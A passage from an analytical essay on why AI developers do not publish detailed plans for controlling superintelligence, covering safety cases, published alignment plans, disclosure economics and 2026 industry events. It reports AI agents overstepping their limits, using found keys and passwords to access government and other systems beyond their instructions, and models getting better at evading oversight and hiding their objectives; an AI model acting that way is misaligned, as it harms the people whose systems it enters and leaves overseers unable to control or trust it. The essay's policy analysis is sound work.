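That is more than twelve times the figure for independent safeguards. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that weakness. So a candid plan has to state what its safeguards have in common as well as how many there are.

### One in a hundred million

Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes Stuart Russell asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. According to Russell, companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or "even one in three", and can neither justify those numbers nor improve them.

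One in ten is ten million times Russell's limit, and one in three is about 33 million times. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Russell's limit applies to each year, whereas people who give odds like one in ten usually seem to mean the total chance of disaster. But a one in ten chance spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, which is still a million times Russell's limit.

Russell's limit is also stricter than some nuclear standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core, which need not hurt anyone outside the plant, is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. A 1% annual risk of losing control would be a hundred times higher than this benchmark, and the accident could be far worse, so it doesn't much matter whether Russell chose the right nuclear figure.

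It would be very hard for a developer to show that it met his standard of an annual risk below one in a hundred million. A rule of thumb in statistics is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. By experience alone, a developer would therefore need 300 million years of operation without losing control. Twelve safeguards that each failed one time in five would be enough in theory, since 0.2¹² is about four in a billion, but only if they failed independently.

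Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents without waiting for them to happen. They know roughly how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and they calculate the risk from the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. They also look for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables every backup generator. AI developers don't have comparable failure rates. They can measure how often a monitor misses attacks devised by their own staff, but not how often it would miss attacks devised by a system more capable than their staff.

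### Why safety cases can't supply the numbers yet

A developer would naturally put such a calculation in a safety case. Two 2026 papers by safety engineering specialists help explain why developers can't do this yet.

Aerospace engineers test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but they also rely on decisions throughout the design that reduce the chance of harm. Most AI safety cases start only at deployment. In those that Feakins and colleagues reviewed, the argument is usually that a finished model is safe because its developer could not find a problem with it. Nobody can tell from this how likely it is that the developer missed a problem.

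Even the step from test results to a conclusion is sometimes missing. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If a model fails all 50 hacking exercises, somebody still has to argue that the exercises were hard enough, that the model was trying, and that attackers won't have better tools. Each of those arguments could be wrong, and a risk estimate that leaves out that possibility will be too low.

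Developers make some of the most important decisions long before they have a finished model to test. Feakins and colleagues mention choosing a new architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A proper safety case would require the developer to weigh that risk before building the model. They also criticise earlier work for implying that an organisation's culture matters only while its models are weak. If anything, they write, people need a safe organisation more when the system is powerful and opaque.

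Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt considers safety cases bad for clear thinking and would rather developers focused on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to the versions AI researchers have produced so far. The dispute is limited, because neither side thinks existing safety cases can certify a dangerous model.

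*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. Writing a good safety case used to show that the engineer understood the system. A good safety case is weaker evidence of understanding when AI tools write much of it and managers have to approve it in a hurry. A developer could then have a well-organised safety case that none of its staff really understood.

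Barrett and colleagues propose that a decision-maker should have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker would also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, and then to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They designed tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

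From the two examples, Barrett and colleagues found that going from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". They also found that a customer such as the robotics company would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, much as an aircraft maker needs one for the engines it buys, but that developers don't make such safety cases available. They found something close to one in a Google DeepMind paper on scheming.

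The register of things not understood is close to what the second premise requires of a developer. The developer would routinely document what it doesn't understand, and an auditor would expect to find those admissions in the paperwork.

### Plans that state their assumptions

Several people have tried to write down more of such a plan than any developer has. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (2024), his best guess at what the company would have to achieve for superhuman AI to go well. Anthropic let him share it, though he warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research published *What's the short timeline plan?*, a partial plan for a company that expected AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. The most detailed attempt is the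 alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, by another writer, reorganises and condenses that roadmap.

All three state their assumptions. Bowman listed seven, including that AI able to replace remote workers would probably arrive this decade if it was possible at all, and that it might lead to far more capable systems within months or years. Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in alignment and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the roadmap for Plan C, a harder case without the international deal that gives *AI 2040* its happier ending. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to spend several months of that lead on safety.

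They also admit how far their plans fall short. Hobbhahn did not think his suggestions were "anywhere near sufficient" and compared them to adding brakes to a car without considering seat belts or airbags. Greenblatt and Larsen call their roadmap a very rough draft and write that misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" if a company follows it. They are unsure what an aligned model should be like, though their best guess is one that follows instructions and does not resist correction. They list "Do nothing and hope" as one approach to the danger that outsiders might secretly plant loyalties in a model.

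Bowman's plan has a gap in the middle. He wrote that before any system becomes capable enough to undermine its developer's safeguards quickly, the developer must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment, or some related goal that is almost as hard and would still rule out a catastrophic loss of control. He expected automated researchers to do much of this work and did not say what the solution would be. His checklist has 19 goals for the period before AI can replace human researchers, six for the period when it roughly can, and none for the period after that, "because we hope not to have any". He thought that by then the company would already have made its most important decisions and AI systems would be better than people at any remaining research.

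The developers' official documents get vaguer in the same way. But Bowman says explicitly that his empty last chapter depends on everything in the second chapter having worked.

Writing assumptions down has already proved useful, because events have tested some of them. Hobbhahn's first line of defence was to keep models reasoning in plain text that people could read and that reflected the real reasons for their actions. He wrote that his view would change significantly if there were evidence that intensive reinforcement learning made this reasoning unreadable, and he described a second line of defence that did not depend on reading it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported that the written reasoning of their newest models is less informative or harder to monitor. Anyone relying on Hobbhahn's plan can see which part these reports undermine and what he would do instead.

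Bowman hoped that interpretability would supply some of the strongest evidence in a safety case, ideally something close to proof that a model has a given property. Such proof would seem to require a complete explanation of how the model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on that goal in December 2025, and Anthropic's team moved its focus away from it a year later. This doesn't defeat the plan in *The Checklist*, since Bowman thought the best outcome was unlikely and named other kinds of evidence to develop, but the plan now depends more on that other evidence.

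Readers also found assumptions that Hobbhahn had stated too strongly or left unexamined. He had written that a plan missing any one of certain measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter replied that readable reasoning and good monitoring would probably be enough to stop the first useful AI researcher from scheming successfully, even without his other safeguards. Hobbhahn agreed that he should have said that leaving out a measure meant taking more risk than humanity should accept. He had treated every step as necessary, which is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of steps that aren't all necessary, and he could correct it because he had written the steps down. Another commenter pointed out that he had assumed governments would not act in time, so his plan left out work that might persuade them to.

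*AI 2040* is the most ambitious of these plans on keeping rivals from going ahead, a problem Bowman and Hobbhahn mostly left aside. Besides making research public, the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to let dozens of companies catch up and to enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computers. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects that might evade the deal, on which team members had different intuitions. Its suggestions for further work include modifying data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them, which people have started working on but not finished.

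An AI Futures Project author also conceded, in a discussion of the plan, that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy to be trusted with humanity's long-term decisions, and wished that the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". The team gives its plan a 3 to 15% chance of being adopted, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

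These plans support the prediction that a candid plan would list open problems and untested assumptions. The evidence is imperfect, because the people who wrote the plans were already worried about AI and none was speaking for a developer. An optimist's list might look better, but it would probably not be empty. Jan Leike, for example, thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable and still describes the hard part as unsolved. A candid plan would be embarrassing mainly in its later steps, since these plans also include much work that developers could start at once, such as building monitors, securing model weights and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

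### Do large projects start with a plan?

The main objection to expecting a detailed plan is that people don't run big, unprecedented projects from one. Shah made this case online when a critic asked whether he had a plan for a misaligned superintelligence. He replied that he didn't think it made sense to have the kind of plan that people worried about AI usually mean. Speaking for himself and not for DeepMind, he said he would forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat.

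The critic thought that a large and important project should have a detailed roadmap, because detail makes it easier to check whether the plan is consistent and likely to work. Shah said this matched his experience of projects of up to about ten person-years, but not of larger ones. He added that start-ups, which also have to do something new, are usually advised against detailed planning.

Others who take the risk seriously partly share his view. Shah referred the critic to Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. Christiano thought that most possible worlds wouldn't have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted, whether or not they survived. But he thought the best worlds would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how each would turn out.

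The comparison with start-ups is not very reassuring. Most start-ups fail, and the losses fall mainly on people who chose to invest in or work for them. The critic instead compared superintelligence with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. He offered odds of at least ten to one that such projects had an early, high-level list of things to try that might plausibly solve their core problems, even if they later discarded many of the details. Shah replied that his team's 2025 paper was certainly a plan by this standard.

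The history mostly supports the critic's narrow claim. In July 1941, about a year before the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project, Britain's MAUD Committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, estimated how much uranium-235 it would need and recommended a way of separating it. In 1942, American scientists could not tell which method of producing bomb material would work, so they pursued several at once. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, Robert Serber lectured new staff on how a bomb should work and what they still had to measure.

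One of the laboratory's main assumptions then turned out to be false. It had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously so often that the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun that July and concentrated on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. It tested an implosion bomb successfully a year later.

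Apollo also had an early outline without a settled method. A NASA group under George Low produced a plan for a crewed Moon landing in February 1961, three months before President Kennedy asked Congress to support one. NASA did not choose its route until July 1962, when it decided to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. Many engineers had expected to land a much larger ship, or to assemble one in Earth orbit. No one could be sure that the Moon's surface would support a lander, so NASA checked by landing a robotic probe, Surveyor 1, in June 1966, three years before the first crewed landing.

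The critic would probably have won the bet. But Shah is right that neither project followed a detailed roadmap, and each would have done worse with one. People at Los Alamos succeeded partly because they knew what the plutonium gun relied on, measured it, and had another method to turn to.

Two successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, are too few to show that planning causes success, and both projects had advantages that alignment researchers lack. Physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and everyone would know whether astronauts had returned from the Moon. Both projects could also recover from some failures. Los Alamos lost time on the plutonium gun, and NASA redesigned the Apollo spacecraft after a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967. A developer that learns at step 5 that its assumption was false may have no chance to redesign anything.

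### A roadmap and a statement of assumptions

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates two things a plan can contain, a fixed roadmap and a statement of assumptions. A roadmap commits a developer to doing certain things in a certain order. In a statement of assumptions, the developer records what has to be true for its current approach to work, how good the evidence is, and what would make it change course.

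Shah has a good argument against committing to specific safety measures in advance. In the *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* interview, he recalled that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such material out. A company that had committed to the old idea would now have to either do something its researchers thought was harmful or break its word. Shah noted that Anthropic had already weakened some of the commitments in its safety framework, and he thought it was right to do so.

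The same example shows why stating assumptions would be useful. A company could have written that it was adding the material because it expected the improvement in models' research ability to outweigh what they learned about evading researchers' tests. When that stopped looking true, the company could have changed course without breaking a promise, and outsiders could have understood why.

DeepMind's paper does this fairly well for systems up to the level it covers. Shah and colleagues list their assumptions and what follows from each. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, they want methods that a developer could put in place at short notice. Because AI may far exceed people in some tasks, they don't rely on human overseers alone. In the online exchange, Shah said that, as he remembered it, the "novel risks from superintelligence" that the paper leaves to later are dangers other than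 misalignment. He also said that the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence. That makes the paper more ambitious than it appears, but the assumption that these defences can scale badly needs evidence.

He complained that hardly anyone outside DeepMind seemed to care whether the paper was consistent or likely to work, but at least one reviewer did. Because the paper stated its assumption that progress will be roughly continuous, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* could ask how large an advance would break that assumption, and it found it unclear how heavily the approach relies on it. The reviewer accepted that developers should mostly plan for gradual progress but wanted them to prepare for a sudden jump as well.

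The second premise therefore still holds despite Shah's objection, because it requires only a statement of assumptions. Shah came close to giving one for the hardest step of the plan. He has said that methods that work on systems too weak to take over must also work on systems that could, that success with current models is weak evidence that they will, and that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. He said that if the team found it was unprepared for what was coming, DeepMind might slow down, pause or talk to governments. He thinks the gap to cross at that point will be much smaller than the gap between today's models and a superintelligence. All of this would fit in one row of the table. Shah offered it as his own opinion, in an interview and a few online comments, and the critic urged him to make sure that DeepMind's leaders had heard it.

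## What admitting ignorance would cost a developer

A developer could write an honest statement of its assumptions and keep it private. According to the fourth premise, it would do so because publishing the statement would hurt it. But silence can also hurt a developer if people take it as a sign that the developer has something to hide. Economists have worked out the conditions under which a firm does better by disclosing bad news than by saying nothing, and AI developers meet only some of them.

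### How silence gives a firm away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how bad a firm can look when it stays silent. Suppose many firms each have a plan, and each plan's quality score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score and wants outsiders to rate the plan as highly as possible. It can prove its score or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If every firm says nothing, outsiders can only rate each one at the average, which is 50. A firm that scores 80 loses 30 points by keeping quiet, so it discloses, and so does every other firm above 50. Outsiders then know that the silent firms score between 0 and 50, and rate them at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then disclose too, which lowers the rating for silence to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until outsiders rate a silent firm at 0 and every firm but the worst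 has disclosed.

If this model described AI developers, the fourth premise would be wrong. A developer with a poor plan would publish it, because otherwise people would assume it had an even worse one. But none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index has published a full plan, so at least one of the model's conditions must not hold.

### Why the unravelling can stop

Disclosure may have a cost of its own, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. A firm that publishes its plan might give useful ideas to rivals, for example. Suppose this costs 20 points, and let t be the score at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet. The silent firms score between 0 and t, so outsiders rate them at t/2:

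t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Firms below 40 stay silent and get a rating of 20. A firm that scores 35 would end up with only 15 if it disclosed.

Verrecchia's disclosure cost is the same whether the news is good or bad. It doesn't include embarrassment, because a low rating already accounts for that. People who say candour would be costly for a developer often mean only that it would look bad, but stopping the unravelling requires some further cost.

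In the model, a developer keeps quiet unless its plan is worth more than twice what it would lose by publishing. A developer with a plan worth 90 points would stay silent only if that loss were at least 45. Unless developers would lose a great deal by publishing, silence from all of them is evidence that none has a good plan.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can also stop when some firms have nothing to disclose. Suppose that out of 200 firms, 100 don't know their own scores, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Those 100 are worth 50 on average. Of the other 100, about t score below the cut-off t, and their average is t/2. The cut-off is the point where the rating for silence equals t:

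(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t) = t, so t ≈ 41

Firms that know they score below about 41 can therefore keep quiet and pass for firms with nothing to disclose.

Something like this may be true of AI developers. Nate Soares guessed in 2022 that Anthropic and DeepMind had pieces of plans but had never agreed on one, so a silent developer might have a bad plan or no agreed plan. But that uncertainty helps a developer with a bad plan only if outsiders think fairly well of developers without one. If outsiders rate a developer without a plan at 10 instead of 50, the cut-off for publishing falls to about 9.5, and nearly every developer with a plan should publish it.

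Both versions assume that firms differ a lot. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, every developer may be near the bottom of the scale. Suppose all of them score between 0 and 10, and outsiders know this. Outsiders would rate a silent developer at 5, so even the best one could gain only 5 points by proving its score. If the harm from publishing outweighs that gain, nobody publishes. Silence then doesn't make any one developer look bad, because outsiders expect it from all of them.

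The developers do even better if outsiders still believe that scores run from 0 to 100. With a disclosure cost of 20, outsiders would rate the silent developers at 20, twice the score the best of them deserves. The first developer to admit how little it knew would hurt its rivals too, because outsiders would suspect them of having the same gaps. This wider suspicion might limit the damage to the candid developer, but it would also give the whole industry a reason to prefer vagueness.

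### A plan that nobody can verify

In these models, a firm can prove its score. A developer can prove that it monitors its coding agents, but not that its plan for a superintelligence would work, because nobody can test the plan. Economists call such claims cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to make and nobody can verify them.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much people can learn from cheap talk. Suppose a developer wants outsiders to rate its plan 10 points higher than it deserves, and outsiders know this. Nobody would believe an exact figure, because a developer whose plan was worth 50 would claim 60, outsiders would subtract 10, and the developer would then have a reason to claim 70.

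Vaguer claims can be believable. In this example, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "weak" for plans below 30 and "strong" for plans above it, which outsiders rate at 15 and 65 respectively. A developer with a plan worth exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from either rating, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Developers below 30 prefer "weak" and those above prefer "strong", so each tells the truth. If developers want to be overrated by 25 points or more, outsiders can't believe even these two messages and learn nothing from them.

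Developers give details about their present monitoring, which outsiders can at least partly check, but are vague about superintelligence, where outsiders can't check their claims. Cheap talk, in which claims carry little weight because no one can verify them, could explain this pattern even if developers didn't fear embarrassment and some had decent plans.

The comparison is limited, though, because outsiders can verify parts of a candid plan, such as whether a developer ran an experiment and how it turned out. They also have less reason to doubt bad news, since a developer that wants a high rating wouldn't invent it. For the same reason, it is surprising that developers volunteer so much bad news. They may be disclosing only what the public already knows, or they may want something other than a high rating, such as support for limits on everyone's training.

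### Whether people read silence as bad news

Unravelling also requires people to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show the true number to another participant, the receiver, or show nothing. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more cash for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

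In theory, only a sender with a 1 should keep quiet, so receivers should treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders disclosed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the hidden ones. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so that the hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. Senders in the experiment predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected generous guesses hid more because hiding worked.

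Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback, and people judging AI developers get almost none. An experimenter can reveal the secret number after each round, but investors and voters may not find out how good a plan for superintelligence was until somebody builds one. Professional investors are probably more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, but many members of the public may not know there is a plan to ask about. A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. The AI Safety Index does something similar by recording when a company has published no strategy.

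### Investors

In autumn 2026, investors had an unusually good chance to react to an admission of ignorance. On 9 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its employee Evan Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (The Washington Times, 2026). He also estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade.

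State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted that such candour would now start to hurt the company. Talking about extinction had done Anthropic little harm, and had even helped it stand out as the careful company. But Anthropic could be liable for what it said in a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. The article predicted that the company would present the danger mostly as a risk of regulation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

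In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic acknowledged that its models' capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safety measures, and that models were getting better at circumventing oversight. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

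Some of the warnings resemble the open problems that a candid plan would list. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic thinks it might become less able to measure its models' alignment because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, and Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

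Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic priced them at $83, above its announced range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

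OpenAI's history suggests that admitting ignorance in general terms does not frighten investors away. The company admitted in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence. Share sales valued it at about $29 billion early that year and $500 billion in October 2025.

Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without the warnings. Their first-day rise of 17% is close to the long-run average for American share offerings, so it doesn't show that investors liked the candour. Investors may also have dismissed the warnings as routine. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

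Even an investor who believed every word might have bought the shares. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares will be worthless to their owners, but so will cash, government bonds and shares in any other company. The danger may be a moral reason not to fund Anthropic, but it gives an investor who cares only about returns no reason to put the money elsewhere.

Investors can put a price on a warning about future sales, such as a delayed product, much more easily than on a warning about human extinction. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit Anthropic's earnings from its most capable models.

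Now that the shares trade every day, outsiders can watch how the price responds when Anthropic admits something. A small effect would be hard to detect, though. On the first day, the price fell about 17%, from $114.99 to around $95, without any new admission about alignment to explain it.

### Governments

Governments could hurt a developer that admitted ignorance far more than investors could, by stopping it from training or selling its models. Senator Bernie Sanders had already threatened action in the Senate when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was slowing down, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.

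President Trump was less alarmed. In late September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he meant to keep it there. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump considered fears about AI overblown and suggested he was planning no crackdown of his own.

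The US government has punished Anthropic for restricting how it could use the company's models. The government wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk, and the two sides were still fighting over this in court when Anthropic published its prospectus. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence does not seem to have brought any comparable penalty.

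Legislation usually takes longer than a few months, so it is too early to say that admissions have no effect on regulation. New rules also would not always hurt the developer that prompted them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing down AI would all benefit Anthropic, partly because rivals would have to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. If Karpf is right, frightening politicians might help Anthropic, and Amodei's support for a slowdown would be weak evidence that he would be willing to publish a list of gaps in Anthropic's own methods.

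### Staff and recruits

A developer's researchers already know roughly how well their employer understands alignment, so they would learn little from an admission of ignorance. The admission might even help the developer keep any researchers who would otherwise feel that their employer was misleading people.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the day before Hubinger's post, after three years working on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported his complaint that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of racing to superintelligence. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril.

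These departures did do some harm to the companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes resignations and former researchers' warnings as part of the background to Sam Altman telling OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals. But Coxon objected to what the companies were doing, and an honest plan would not have changed that unless it led them to slow down. Hubinger's reply, in which he agreed about the danger and said that Anthropic was trying its best, came after the resignation, so it could not have caused it.

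State of AI reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. Candour about the dangers had helped the company recruit him. A company that recruits people because they worry about extinction should expect some of them to leave when they decide it isn't doing enough.

Pay gives a rough idea of how hard developers still compete for staff. Karpf mentions Anthropic advertisements offering around $400,000 for entry-level jobs, and pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for top engineers at its competitors. Intense competition for scarce skills explains such high pay at least as well as the possibility that some people need a lot of persuading to work on a technology that might kill them. Two well-known resignations don't show that admitting ignorance makes it harder to hire.

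### The public

The public knows far less than researchers do, so candour could change its opinion more. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, David Krueger, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, welcomed AI company leaders' recent gestures towards a pause, but said they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is and how unprepared they are".

Krueger wrote before Hubinger's post and Anthropic's prospectus appeared, so his charge is now less accurate. In September, anyone who reads the news could have learned from an employee's post that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The company had issued no response when State of AI wrote about the post the same day. The prospectus is official, but it is 335 pages long and written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800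 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that it covers little of the risk to everyone else and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them.

When companies speak to the public, they risk not being believed. Some people suspected that Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt ahead of the share sale, although a company about to sell shares would be unlikely to want headlines about its lack of a plan. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but still concludes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic also made safety part of its sales pitch. Before ringing the bell to open trading on 19 November, Amodei said AI would go much better if people were obsessed with safety.

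If people don't believe a company's frightening admission, the company avoids some of the consequences. Their disbelief also makes candour less useful to a developer that sincerely wants the public to support a slowdown. A detailed list of failed experiments would be harder to dismiss as marketing than another warning about extinction, so it could also do the developer more harm.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

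OpenAI has gone beyond admitting a problem and stopped work because of one. It first halted development in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing work on its most advanced models and shifting resources to safety.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours later OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards",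 Condon reported, and it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

OpenAI later described this pause as a competitive burden, which is plausible because rivals could keep training while it waited. But the burden came from stopping. OpenAI could in principle have disclosed the incidents and kept training, or stopped without saying why, so the pause doesn't directly show that admitting problems harms a developer.

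In practice, admitting ignorance is hard to separate from acting on it. Once a developer has said publicly that it lacks the safeguards it needs, continuing development looks reckless. A specific admission may burden a developer partly because people expect it to act on what it admitted. Even so, the burden was not ruinous for OpenAI, which in November still had one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

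### General and specific admissions

All this supports a serious objection to the argument. Developers have admitted for years that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and have kept attracting money and staff. If the admission does them so little harm, fear of making it can't be the reason they don't publish plans.

One reply is that a general admission harms a developer less than a specific one. "Nobody has solved alignment" applies equally to every developer and doesn't affect any product on sale today. Hubinger himself said that the risk from current models was low. A developer would risk more by announcing that it plans to release a certain model in June 2028, that its monitoring will not work on that model, and that it has no replacement for the monitoring. Customers could delay their purchases, regulators could ask for evidence before June, and everyone could see whether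 the developer released the model anyway.

Investors could also estimate the cost of admitting ignorance. Suppose they expect the model to earn $40 billion in its first year. If the announcement persuades them that there is a one-in-four chance of a year's delay, they will cut their forecast for that year by about $10 billion, whereas a warning about human extinction might not change it.

OpenAI came close to testing this reply when it made an admission about a particular product shortly before releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which the company's Preparedness Framework requires new safeguards before development continues. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and people were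 using it so heavily that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui.

So an admission about a named product isn't always costly. But this one may have been unusually easy to make, because customers who are warned that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn how capable it is. A developer that said it could not tell whether its new model had hidden aims would get no such benefit, and businesses that wanted to give the model access to their customer records would have a good reason to wait.

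Anthropic's prospectus was specific about past cybersecurity incidents but vague about future risks. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It named no model or date in its warnings about the future. It said that safety measures may fall behind capabilities, but not which measure is likely to fail first or what it would hold back if that happened.

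Developers' behaviour gives the reply some indirect support. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases making the promise depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic became more willing to talk about general dangers. We would expect this if specific statements hurt developers more than general ones. But a promise to pause commits a developer to act, which an admission of ignorance need not do. Rohin Shah's reason for avoiding fixed commitments, that they can turn out to be mistaken, would also explain why developers weakened or dropped their promises.

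The reply is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly, because no developer has published a dated list of the safeguards that its future products will need and that it doesn't yet have. The fourth premise is strongest if it covers only such lists, rather than admissions in general.

The share sale should also have changed what developers expect. The senders in the laboratory hid bad numbers because they correctly predicted that receivers would judge silence too generously. Before November 2026, Anthropic's leaders could reasonably have feared that a frank account of the dangers would ruin the offering. They have since seen investors pay a record sum after reading one. If Anthropic still publishes no itemised plan, a general fear of admitting ignorance will be a weaker explanation than before the sale. Its leaders might still fear that a specific list would hurt sales, or they might have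 reasons for silence unrelated to looking unprepared.

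## Secrecy and legal liability as explanations

A developer that knew exactly how it meant to control a superintelligence might still not publish its plan. The plan could help rivals or attackers, and the company's lawyers might expect it to be used against the company in court. Neither reason has to do with embarrassment, and each predicts behaviour that outsiders can look for.

### Who else would read the plan

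Suppose a developer wrote that its monitors would fail on a model that could plan a week's work without writing anything down, and that it expected to train such a model next June. A rival reading this safety disclosure would learn that the developer thinks it can build the model, and when. An attacker who wanted to misuse the model would learn which safeguard was going to fail.

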